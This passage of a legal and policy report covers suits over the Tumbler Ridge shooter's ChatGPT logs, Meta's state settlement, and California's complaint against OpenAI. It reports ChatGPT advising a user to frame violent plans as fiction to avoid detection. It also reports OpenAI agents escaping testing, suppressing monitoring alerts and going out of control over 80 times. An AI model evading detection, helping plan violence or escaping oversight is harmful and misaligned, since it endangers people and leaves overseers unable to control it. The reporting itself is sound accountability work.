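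LawAI thinks a duty to warn could be easier to justify for AI platforms than for therapists, because platforms promise their users less confidentiality. One problem it lists is that violence is hard to predict. According to Lawfare, OpenAI required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm before calling the police. With a much lower threshold, OpenAI might have reported this user, but it would also have reported many people who were only writing fiction or venting anger.

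The victims do have one advantage over some other plaintiffs because employees had read the conversations. In another suit, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) does not mention any employee who read those messages. A court may have to decide whether a company "knows" something only its software has detected.

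On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the Tumbler Ridge conversations secret. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a federal law on stored communications. Corley replied that the police had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law applied to ChatGPT. She found a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already revealed so much, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed redactions of instructions for making weapons, but refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor are central to the case.

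The plaintiffs must file less redacted complaints by 8 December. The complete logs will take longer because the two sides still have to propose redactions to them, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) explains. The logs run to more than 4,000 pages.

So far, the public has learned more from journalists than from the court. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid detection, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The full logs will show what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote, but not what OpenAI's staff told their managers. That would have to come from internal messages or testimony, and the lawsuits don't appear to have made any public yet.

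On 17 December, Corley will hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. Courts there generally forbid parties from using discovery documents outside the lawsuit, so a move could make the internal warning harder for the public to see.

### The states' case against Meta

The states' case against Meta, which reached trial, grew out of an investigation that followed the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports on internal Facebook research, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked the research. In 2023, 29 states sued, alleging that Meta had designed its platforms to addict children and hidden the risks. The court largely refused to dismiss the case in 2024 and denied summary judgment in June 2026, according to *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (California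 Attorney General, 2026).

The trial opened on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta's research found harmful experiences among young users at rates well above those the company disclosed. The states also confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with his public promotion of a feature that encourages people to take breaks. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used it. The testimony and documents presented at trial were evidence rather than allegations in a complaint, and Meta's lawyers could challenge them in public.

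Meta agreed to settle on 26 August, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. The judge approved the $17.1 billion deal the same day (Atkins, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, 2026). Meta will pay over ten years, so the average annual payment is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and together paying the same amount (The Korea Times, *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

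The jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone, and Meta denied the allegations throughout. But the settlement creates a new source of information, because an independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's records and can report directly to the attorneys general. A court order also bars Meta from making misleading claims about its safety features, and the states can enforce that order without starting a new lawsuit.

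Meta had also withheld many documents as privileged. Two days before the settlement, the states' lawyers asked the judge to make Meta recheck all its privilege claims, arguing that it could hardly have described the wrong legal standard in only one document (Atkins, 2026). On 22 September, after the states had settled, the judge ordered Meta to re-review 300 documents for the remaining plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use for attorney-client privilege (Atkins, 2026). This dispute is separate from the one over the four documents and the crime-fraud exception. The order does not require Meta to release any documents, and Meta may conclude that many of the 300 are privileged.

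### California's suit against OpenAI

California could sue OpenAI without waiting for an injured person to do so. In its November 2026 complaint, the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. The state's lawyers could demand information before suing, and they served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October.

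The most important new information came from that investigation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. This is the company's own count, and it does not mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and sent mainly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Outsiders therefore don't know how serious most of the incidents were.

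OpenAI had already published some of the other evidence. In October, for example, it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that every major AI company has identified this problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. This response may help show that OpenAI acted responsibly after the attack, but it does not answer the claim that the company misled the public about its safeguards beforehand.

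California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That argument could discourage companies from warning the public, though the complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped their testing environment. Discovery could test that allegation, and could uncover the warning about poor monitoring that the two employees reportedly gave executives.

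The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can also count each misleading statement separately, which could make the total much larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably matter more. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

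Florida also sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued in October over a variety of alleged misconduct. These eight states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers, so the similarity of their complaints doesn't show that eight separate investigations reached the same conclusion. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that large passages are identical.
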